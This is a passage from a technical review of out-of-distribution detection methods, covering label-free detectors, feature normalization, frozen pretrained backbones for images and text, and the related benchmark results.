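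They also prove that a finite random sample always has some chance of missing a class. The risk is greater in practice because nobody can collect data from the future. Disease images collected today, for example, cannot include diseases that have yet to appear.

Exact independence is rare, so Yang, Yu and Desell use Fano's inequality for cases where the features contain a little information about the label. If e is the error rate of a prediction among K labels, then

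H_b(e) + e log₂(K − 1) ≥ H(label) − I(z; label)

where H(label) is the uncertainty about the label in bits and H_b(e) is the uncertainty about whether the prediction is wrong. With four equally common shapes and features that carry 0.1 bits about them, at least 58% of shape predictions must be wrong, compared with 75% for guessing.

The limit is much looser for detection, which has only two possible answers. With equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs and 0.1 bits of information about which is which, the inequality allows an error rate as low as 32%, compared with 50% for guessing. Under approximate blindness, a detector therefore cannot be reliable, but it could still perform well above chance.

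### Tests on held-out classes

To test for blindness, Yang, Yu and Desell proposed adjacent OOD detection, in which the ID and OOD images come from the same dataset. They randomly held out 25% of the classes as OOD data, trained on the rest, and repeated this with three different splits. They used three datasets:

- 35,887 photographs of faces showing seven expressions
- 16,185 photographs of cars in 196 classes, each a specific make, model and year
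- 101,000 photographs of food in 101 categories

The label-free detectors included SSD, the diffusion inpainting detector LMD, and the Mahalanobis distance on rotation-trained features. The supervised baseline was an ordinary classifier, with its highest class probability used as the score. CLIPN, a version of CLIP that can also recognise when a description does not fit an image, needed no training on the ID images. The table gives average AUROCs in percent.

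| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| SSD | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| Rotation features | 46.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| Diffusion, perceptual difference | 54.7 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| Diffusion, pixel difference | 55.3 | 51.6 | 52.5 |
| CLIPN, highest class probability | 58.7 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| CLIPN, "agree to differ" score | 44.2 | 81.1 | 84.9 |

SSD trails the supervised classifier by 14 to 17 points on every dataset. On faces, its results varied by 4.5 points between splits, so its average of 55.0 is hard to distinguish from chance. Photographs of faces differ in many ways besides expression, and a contrastive network can match two copies of the same photograph without using the expression. In an example that Yang, Yu and Desell visualized, the network's features did not depend strongly on the regions that convey expression, such as the eyebrows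 and mouth.

The same kind of contrastive network detected far OOD data much better than held-out classes. With the distance to nearby training features as the score, its AUROC was between 98.1 and 99.8 when the OOD images came from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, but only between 52.0 and 61.1 on the held-out classes. A network can therefore distinguish an airplane from a car and still do little better than chance at distinguishing unfamiliar kinds of car from those it was trained on.

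CLIPN's results show the value of labels from pretraining. Its training captions often named makes of car and types of food, and it beat the supervised classifier on the car and food datasets. But captions containing "angry" often accompanied pictures without a human face, such as a clenched fist, and on faces two of CLIPN's three scores fell below chance.

### How well the experiment supports the theorem

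The theorem applies to features that contain only the information the training task needs, but real encoders keep some extra information. SimCLR's loss has no term that directly penalizes this, so Yang, Yu and Desell rely on the idea that deep networks compress their inputs as they learn. But SSD takes its features from before the projection head, where much information about rotation survived in the 2020 SimCLR experiments, even though training rewarded the network for ignoring it.

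The training task may also require the information that defines the classes. In the example with coloured shapes, a network trained to tell all the images apart could not succeed by colour alone, because a red circle and a red square have the same colour. Contrastive learning sets this kind of task, so the network can ignore shape only if other details are enough to distinguish the images, or if the random alterations remove shape as a clue. By the same reasoning, SimCLR's colour distortion could make it poor at detecting new classes defined by colour.

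SSD scored 64.4 on food, varying by only 0.8 points between splits, which shows that its features were not completely blind to the held-out classes. On cars, poor features could explain the failure just as well as blindness could. Holding out a quarter of the classes left only about 6,100 training images, and SSD's own experiments had shown that more training images improve detection. The researchers also reduced every image to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes some of the fine detail that separates one model year from another.

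The supervised baseline is also weak, with an FPR95 of 88.2% on faces, 88.8% on cars and 81.1% on food. Random scores would give 95%, so labels helped, but not enough to make the detector safe to rely on. Besides labels, the classifier and SSD differ in their scores and in how many epochs they trained for. The label-free networks also had a little help from labels, because the researchers chose which version of each network to keep by testing its features with a nearest-neighbour classifier.

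Contrastive features did better when the researchers split the CIFAR datasets in the same way.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier | 85.3 | 78.3 |
| SSD | 77.6 | 70.2 |
| Rotation features | 71.1 | 47.9 |

Here SSD trails the classifier by only about eight points. On CIFAR-10 the results depend heavily on the split, varying by 8.0 points for SSD and 5.9 for the classifier. Yang, Yu and Desell suggest that on these datasets SimCLR learns more relevant features and the classes look less alike. This fits their general argument that success depends on how much information the features contain about the classes. Holding out classes is therefore not enough to make label-free detection fail.

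The experiments are therefore good evidence that a detector can score well on far OOD data and still miss new classes within the same domain. They are weaker evidence for the theorem's explanation, because nobody measured the mutual information between the features and the labels.

### How much labels add

*When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Sun and Li, 2024) studies the benefit of labels without assuming that features trained without them are blind. It represents the ID data as a graph whose points are altered copies of images. Two copies are strongly connected if they are likely to come from the same original. Labels add connections between images of the same class.

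A form of contrastive learning is equivalent to computing features from the main eigenvectors of this graph's connection matrix. OOD images receive features according to their connections to the ID images. Du and colleagues then ask how well a linear classifier could separate the two groups, with and without the label connections. Their simplified result is

G ≥ c · [1 + ‖B‖² (2N² − ‖A‖²)] · ‖q‖²

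G is how much adding labels lowers an upper bound on the classifier's error, and c is a positive factor. A contains the connections among the N ID points without labels, B contains those between OOD and ID points, and q describes how strongly each ID point is connected to the labelled classes. ‖ ‖² denotes the sum of the squared entries. The expression in square brackets increases with ‖B‖², so the guaranteed benefit of labels is greater for near OOD data.

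A simulation with three ID classes illustrates this. Labels reduced the linear classifier's error from 0.09 to zero for near OOD data, but the error for far OOD data was already zero without them. The formula does not directly guarantee fewer mistakes, because G compares upper bounds on the error, and a lower upper bound does not necessarily mean a lower error.

They also trained networks on the CIFAR datasets with and without labels. To measure what the features contained, they trained a linear classifier on 75% of the OOD dataset and tested it on the rest. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, labels raised the AUROC from 85.9% to 89.0% against CIFAR-10, but only from 99.96% to 99.97% against SVHN.

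This procedure requires examples of the OOD data, so a label-free detector cannot use it. Although Du and colleagues used a different network and loss from SSD, their 85.9%, well above the 69.6% of SSD's distance, shows that features trained without labels can hold a good deal of information about this near-OOD pair. A detector may fail because its features lack such information or because it cannot find the information without OOD examples.

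When they trained the linear classifier on a collection of unrelated images instead, labels mattered more. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, they raised the AUROC against CIFAR-10 by 12.3 points, to 67.7%. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the pattern was less clear:

| OOD data | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (near) | 86.7 | 92.4 |
| SVHN (far) | 91.7 | 98.4 |
| Textures (far) | 98.1 | 97.6 |

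Labels improved detection slightly more on SVHN than on CIFAR-100, and they made detection of textures slightly worse. Their benefit therefore does not depend only on whether the OOD data are near or far.

### Uses that remain acceptable

Yang, Yu and Desell conclude that no label-free detector can work for every possible set of classes, but they still accept such detectors for some tasks, such as those in which missing a new class does no harm. If a system only has to detect that some disease is present, it does not matter whether it treats a new disease as a familiar one.

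Label-free detection may also be suitable for a domain whose classes are already complete. For example, no new types of Second World War aircraft will appear, so a representative collection of images could almost eliminate the risk of adjacent OOD data. The method may also work if users expect only near and far OOD inputs, or if the training task depends closely on the features that define the classes.

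For other uses, they recommend research on detectors that learn from one or a few labelled examples. Even a few labels could prevent the complete independence that the theorem requires, but how many labels adjacent OOD detection needs is still unknown.

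## 2021 to 2026: Mahalanobis distance on large pretrained models

SSD trained its encoder on the ID images alone, so its features could lack any distinction that training on those images did not require. A user can instead take a network pretrained on a far larger dataset, freeze its weights, and fit only the detector to the ID data. Müller and Hein note that the best results usually come from networks pretrained on large datasets, some of them private, so most users could not repeat the training. Barkley and colleagues add that one frozen backbone can serve many tasks, while fine-tuning creates a separate model to maintain for each.

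The Mahalanobis distance can work well on one backbone and fail on another that classifies images equally well, and several studies have tried to find out why.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

A Gaussian reduces the ID features to a mean and a covariance matrix. The main alternative keeps the training features themselves and measures how far a new image lies from the closest ones. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, divide every feature vector by its length, compute the distance from the new vector z to each training vector, and sort the distances. The outlier score is the k-th smallest:

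r_k(z) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

If the sorted distances begin 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and k is 3, the score is 0.7. A larger k prevents a few unusual training images near z from making z look in-distribution. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet.

This score is also a density estimate. Of the n training vectors, k lie within the distance r_k of z. On a unit sphere in m dimensions, the area within a small distance r grows as r^(m−1), so the estimated density is

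p̂(z) = k / (c · n · r_k(z)^(m−1))

where c is a constant. Ranking images by distance is therefore the same as ranking them by low estimated density, but the density can have any shape. It is the right ranking if OOD features are equally likely everywhere outside the dense ID region, which is the assumption Sun and colleagues make in their theoretical analysis.

Sun and colleagues had reason to avoid the Gaussian, because a statistical test rejected normality for the features of each class. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 38.5% over four OOD datasets, compared with 63.2% for SSD+, the version of SSD that uses labels. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the nearest-neighbour score had an FPR95 of 38.8% and SSD+ had 45.5%. The nearest-neighbour score needs no labels, but Sun and colleagues trained all these encoders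 with labels.

Mislabelled test images inflate the ImageNet figures. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet classes in so many images from Places, one of the four OOD datasets, that even a perfect detector would accept about 57% of the dataset as in-distribution. The nearest-neighbour score accepted 59.2%.

Storing every training feature can take a lot of memory, but a small sample works almost as well. With 1% of ImageNet's training images and k reduced to 10, the average FPR95 rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%.

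The nearest-neighbour score's advantage over the Mahalanobis distance does not hold for most other networks. Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet classifiers and found an average FPR95 of 48.9% for the nearest-neighbour score and 42.5% for the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. One of the classifiers was a ResNet-50 trained with a labelled contrastive loss, like the one Sun and colleagues used. On its original features, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 95.5% of OOD images, about as many as random scores would. When the features were divided by their length, it accepted 44.5%, slightly fewer than the nearest-neighbour score's 47.0%. This division matters just as much for the nearest-neighbour score, whose FPR95 rose by 61 points when Sun and colleagues left it out.

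### Why feature length matters

If the features of a class were Gaussian, their lengths would hardly vary, because nearly all samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie in a thin shell. Their squared lengths would be close to the average, Tr Σ + ‖μ‖².

Müller and Hein found that the lengths of feature vectors varied much more in networks on which the Mahalanobis distance did badly. In SwinV2-B, a transformer that classifies ImageNet with 87.1% accuracy, the lengths differed greatly between classes, and some images within a class had feature vectors of extreme length. This is a problem for a detector that uses the same covariance matrix for every class.

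Suppose two classes are equally common. In some direction, the first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has a standard deviation of 4, and their vectors have lengths of 10 and 40. The shared variance is (1² + 4²)/2 = 8.5. An OOD image three standard deviations from the first class's mean adds only 3²/8.5 ≈ 1.1 to the squared distance in this direction, while an ordinary image from the second class adds 16/8.5 ≈ 1.9 on average, so the OOD image looks more normal. Dividing every vector by its length gives both classes a standard deviation of about 0.1. The OOD image then adds 9, compared with an average of 1 for ID images.

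In SwinV2-B, images with short feature vectors got low outlier scores whether they were ID or OOD. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the OOD vectors and got worse when they shortened them. This dependence on vector length also explains why the Mahalanobis distance often fails to flag plain black or grey images, since images with little variation tend to produce weak activations and short vectors.

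Their method, Mahalanobis++, divides each vector by its length, as SSD does, before computing the class means, the shared covariance and the distances. SSD's contrastive training compares only the directions of vectors, but Müller and Hein showed that normalizing also helps networks that weren't trained this way. Mahalanobis++ needs class labels to compute the means, but no OOD data. The table gives FPR95 averaged over the 44 networks, with ImageNet as the ID data.

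| Score | Five OOD datasets | NINCO only |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 52.7% | 58.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% | 61.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 42.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 41.8% | 49.2% |
| Relative distance, normalized features | 38.9% | 43.2% |

The improvement is largest on NINCO, the hand-checked near-OOD dataset, where SwinV2-B's FPR95 fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Müller and Hein also tested the detectors on the 17 sets of simple synthetic images from the NINCO study. A detector failed a set if it accepted at least 10% of the images. The plain distance failed 5 sets with a ConvNeXtV2, 10 with a SwinV2 and 14 with a CLIP transformer, while Mahalanobis++ failed none with any of the three models.

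Normalization made the average worse for three of the 44 networks. Two of these were vision transformers (ViTs) trained with a particular combination of data augmentation and regularization that already made their vectors fairly even in length. For one of them, FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3%. Length can also be a useful signal, and CSI uses longer vectors as evidence that data is ID. But Müller and Hein found ordinary pretrained networks in which OOD vectors were longer than ID ones, so no single rule about length works for every backbone.

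### Choosing how much length to remove

Janiak and colleagues made the amount of normalization adjustable:

φ_β(z) = z / ‖z‖^β

A vector of length ‖z‖ then has length ‖z‖^(1−β). Setting β = 0 leaves the vectors unchanged, and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. With β = 0.5, lengths of 16 and 64 become 4 and 8, so their ratio falls from 4 to 2. A negative β exaggerates differences in length. When Janiak and colleagues tried values from −2 to 2, the best value varied widely across networks and OOD datasets.

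A user without OOD data cannot search for the best value directly, so they looked for properties of the ID features that predict success. One is local intrinsic dimension, which they estimate from the distances r_j between an image's features and its j-th nearest neighbour:

m(z) = −[ (1/k) Σ_j log(r_j / r_k) ]⁻¹

The number of neighbours within a given distance grows faster with that distance in higher dimensions. Doubling the distance doubles the count along a line and quadruples it on a flat surface. They used k = 50 and averaged m over the dataset.

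The other property is how quickly variance within the classes falls from one eigenvector to the next. Its measure is s, the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the eigenvalues in descending order. If each eigenvalue is 1% smaller than the one before, s is about −0.01.

Among the backbones they tested, those with a lower product m·|s| tended to detect OOD images better. They interpret this as a trade-off in which classes must be compact for OOD images to stand out if features vary locally in only a few directions, but can be looser if features vary in many, because OOD images then have more ways to deviate.

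To choose β, Janiak and colleagues compute m·|s| on held-out ID images for each candidate value and pick the most pronounced peak or dip away from the ends of the range. For most networks this is a peak, although a low product was a good sign when comparing networks. They acknowledge that a relationship between networks need not determine the best β for a single network, so the rule needs a separate justification.

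They offer one based on how much the scores of ID images vary. If δ is an image's deviation from the mean, its squared Mahalanobis distance S splits exactly into two factors:

S = ‖δ‖² · W, where W = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ / ‖δ‖²

W depends only on the direction of the deviation and is large when that direction has little ID variance. Taking logarithms and computing the variance over ID images gives

Var(log S) = Var(log ‖δ‖²) + Var(log W) + 2 Cov(log ‖δ‖², log W)

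The covariance is usually negative, so the two factors partly offset each other. As β increased, Var(log S) rose for a ViT but fell for BEiTv2 (another transformer) and CLIP, which helps explain why no single β suits all three models.

The practical gain is small. Over 12 transformers, average FPR95 was 37.2% without normalization, 36.0% with full normalization (β = 1) and 35.3% with the chosen β. The rule for choosing β is most useful when full normalization would make detection worse. On one ViT, full normalization raised FPR95 from 35.7% to 38.7%, while the chosen β kept it at 35.8%. On a CLIP model, full normalization lowered FPR95 from 33.5% to 27.8%, and the chosen β lowered it further to 26.4%.

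This method uses no OOD data, but it needs class labels for both the distances and the slope s. Janiak and colleagues also examined the distance from a single mean, which needs no labels. That distance's success depended mainly on the covariance of the whole dataset, so a rule based on variation within classes might not work for it.

### One Gaussian without labels

Barkley and colleagues asked whether the features of a frozen backbone are good enough to make labels unnecessary. They tested two detectors on 59 pairings of a backbone with a detection task, 51 with images and 8 with text.

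One is the distance from a single mean, as in SSD, with 10⁻⁴ added to the diagonal of the covariance matrix so that the matrix can always be inverted.

The other, ReSCOPED, uses the density near each feature vector instead of fitting one shape to the whole dataset. It trains a small diffusion model, with about 8 million parameters, on the ID features, then applies the SCOPED test to features instead of pixels. Training takes about two minutes on one graphics processor.

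ReSCOPED needs no labels, but Barkley and colleagues chose its noise level by testing SVHN against CelebA, then used that level throughout. Performance was close to its best over a broad range of noise levels for both images and text, so the exact choice probably matters little. Too little noise leaves the detector sensitive to tiny variations in the features, and too much removes the structure it needs.

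The main image results use DINOv3 in three sizes. The figures are AUROCs. The in-distribution data is CIFAR-10 for the SVHN and CIFAR-100 columns and ImageNet-200 for the SSB-hard and NINCO columns.

| DINOv3 size | Detector | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | SSB-hard | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Mahalanobis | 0.997 | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| Base | Mahalanobis | 0.990 | 0.923 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
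| Large | Mahalanobis | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.865 | 0.908 |
| Small | ReSCOPED | 0.994 | 0.864 | 0.617 | 0.612 |
| Base | ReSCOPED | 0.968 | 0.919 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
| Large | ReSCOPED | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.855 | 0.910 |

With the Mahalanobis distance, a larger backbone is much better at detecting near OOD data. From the small model to the large one, AUROC rises by 0.106 against CIFAR-100 and by 0.208 against NINCO, but falls slightly against SVHN. Results also differ between backbones of the same size. Among base-sized models, the newer DINOv3 is much better than DINOv2 at detecting far OOD data (0.990 compared with 0.829 against SVHN) but worse at detecting near OOD data (0.923 compared with 0.952 against CIFAR-100).

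The choice of detector matters less on the large model. On ImageNet-200, the average gap between the two detectors shrinks from 0.093 with the small model to 0.037 with the base model and 0.005 with the large one. Barkley and colleagues conclude that a strong backbone makes the useful signal available to both simple and complex detectors. However, they tested only two detectors. Of these, the plain Mahalanobis distance requires less computation.

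The ImageNet-200 results are more informative than the CIFAR ones, which leave little room for improvement. Järve and colleagues reported an average near-OOD AUROC of 0.816 for nearest neighbours on a ResNet-18 trained with ImageNet-200's labels. With a single Gaussian, the small DINOv3 averages 0.707 and the large one averages 0.887. Mislabelled images limit scores on SSB-hard to about 0.79 when all 1,000 ImageNet classes are ID. With only 200 ID classes, images of the other 800 are OOD, so a score of 0.865 is possible.

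### Whether near OOD still needs fine-tuning

In 2021, Fort and colleagues argued that strong near-OOD detection required fine-tuning a large transformer on labelled ID images. Frozen features seemed inadequate at the time. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.672 on features from a frozen ViT and 0.962 on features from a fine-tuned one.

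ReSCOPED with the large DINOv3 reaches 0.943 on this pair without labels or fine-tuning. With the datasets swapped, the single-Gaussian distance reaches 0.970, compared with 0.985 for the fine-tuned transformer. Fine-tuning is therefore no longer necessary for good results on these datasets, although the fine-tuned model from 2021 is still 1.5 to 1.9 points ahead. Because the frozen backbone is newer than the fine-tuned one, the comparison does not show whether fine-tuning has become less useful. A fine-tuned DINOv3 might do better than either.

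### Text and language models

The same detectors work on text once each passage has a single feature vector. Barkley and colleagues obtained one by averaging a language model's hidden states for the passage's tokens (words or parts of words). They compared BERT, an older and smaller model, with three sizes of Qwen3, a modern family.

One test uses CLINC150, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, where the OOD inputs fall outside the assistant's known categories. The other uses sentences from film reviews (SST) as ID data and text from other sources as OOD data. The table gives AUROCs.

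| Language model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

The two detectors again converge as the backbone grows. The newer models have a clear advantage only on CLINC150, where ID and OOD requests are similar in style. The largest Qwen3 scores 0.903 there, compared with 0.821 for the best fine-tuned BERT method. On SST, where the OOD text comes from different sources, frozen BERT with a single Gaussian does better than any Qwen3 model, and fine-tuned BERT does better still (0.981).

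These scores can filter the prompts sent to a chatbot. A language model computes the hidden states that the detector needs while processing the prompt, before it writes an answer. The detector can therefore score the prompt without running the language model again, and the chatbot can refuse a flagged request or pass it to another system. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, ReSCOPED adds 5.4 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card.

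Barkley and colleagues also scored requests word by word, with a threshold that accepts 99% of ID requests. The first few scores were unstable because they averaged only a few tokens and ReSCOPED was fitted to complete requests. In their example, a familiar request fell below the threshold as words were added, while an unfamiliar one stayed above it for most of its length. Two requests are too few to show how often such a filter would make mistakes. A high score means only that a request differs from those used to fit the detector, so the language model may still be able to answer it.

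### Finding class names without labels

CLIP can also be used for OOD detection, because it places images and text in the same feature space. Most CLIP detectors compare an image with the names of the ID classes, which someone must supply. *ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, 2025) finds suitable names automatically from a list of about 79,000 English nouns and adjectives.

ClusterMine groups the unlabelled ID images by their CLIP features, using 4,000 clusters for ImageNet. It matches each image to the closest word on the list, then selects the most common word in each cluster. The selected words become the positives, and the rest become the negatives. This keeps words that match only a few stray images out of the positives. Several clusters can share the same word, so the number of clusters does not have to match the number of classes.

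A new image with features h gets the score

S(x) = Σ_pos exp(h·z/τ) / [Σ_pos exp(h·z/τ) + Σ_neg exp(h·z/τ)]

where z is the feature vector of a word, τ is a temperature and a low score marks an image as OOD. Suppose there is one positive word and one negative word, and τ is 0.05. An image with similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 to them scores e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁵) ≈ 0.73. If the similarities are the other way round, it scores 0.27.

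With a large CLIP model and ImageNet as the ID data, ClusterMine's AUROC averaged 0.946 over six OOD datasets, compared with 0.925 for a standard CLIP detector given the true class names and 0.901 for the Mahalanobis distance with labels. ClusterMine was also fairly robust to changes in appearance. When Adaloglou and colleagues replaced the ID test images with sketches of the same classes, its average fell only to 0.925, although blurring and similar damage reduced it to 0.889.

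With a smaller CLIP model, ClusterMine did better than AdaNeg on near OOD, averaging 0.803 compared with 0.767, but worse on far OOD, averaging 0.896 compared with 0.964. AdaNeg knows the class names and adjusts its negative words as test images arrive.

ClusterMine needs no labels for the ID images, but it depends on the human-written captions used to train CLIP and on a word list that contains suitable words. The list came from WordNet, which also supplied ImageNet's class names, so it suits this benchmark unusually well. With a different list of about 270,000 words, ClusterMine found only 28% of the true class names instead of 76%, and the AUROC fell to 0.929. Two of the six OOD datasets consist of other ImageNet-21k classes, whose names also come from WordNet, so the negative words probably include the names of many classes that the detector is supposed to flag as OOD.

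### Classes the backbone has already seen

A similar objection applies to every large backbone. A benchmark treats CIFAR-100's classes as unfamiliar to a detector fitted on CIFAR-10, but the enormous image collection used to pretrain the network probably includes most of them. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) introduces the name PT-OOD for OOD data that resemble the pretraining data, and points out that earlier research assumed OOD inputs were new to the network. It also suggests that the pretraining method affects how well such data can be detected.

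OOD detection is still a valid task when the pretraining data overlap with the OOD data, because data are usually defined as OOD relative to the ID distribution, regardless of what the backbone was trained on. A backbone that recognises foreign objects can only help a factory detect them on a conveyor belt. The overlap becomes a problem when people use benchmark results to predict performance on something absent from pretraining, such as a new disease or a new kind of device.

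A network can learn what a leopard looks like without seeing the leopard photographs in CIFAR-100, so checking for duplicate images can't rule out that it learned a test class during pretraining. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports a search of CLIP's pretraining data for images from 35 evaluation datasets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and nine datasets had no overlap.

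A better test is to remove the relevant classes and repeat the pretraining. *OpenPatch* (2023), which presents a detector for three-dimensional objects, removed every class that matched or was related to those in its ID and test data. Performance fell slightly, and the paper attributes most of the drop to having less pretraining data. Confirming this would require another run with the same number of unrelated objects removed. The result is encouraging, but it concerns 3D shapes and a much smaller pretraining dataset than those used for the largest image backbones.

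The evidence for photographs is indirect. Bitterwolf and colleagues' ImageNet-21k comparison suggests that overlap with the exact OOD classes matters little. But they also found that networks pretrained only on ImageNet-21k were the best detectors overall. This could reflect either good general features or exposure to similar objects. Ding and colleagues' tumour experiment suggests that exposure to the general domain can matter a great deal. Barkley and colleagues did not test how pretraining overlap affected their DINOv3 results.

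None of these studies of frozen backbones tests adjacent OOD by holding out some classes of a single image dataset. SSB-hard comes closest, because it and ImageNet-200 both draw their classes from the wider ImageNet collection, but those classes are far more varied than car models or facial expressions. CLINC150 is a comparable test for text. The single Gaussian on DINOv3 remains untested on the face, car and food datasets where SSD did poorly. CLIPN's uneven results on those datasets suggest the outcome would depend on the pretraining data.
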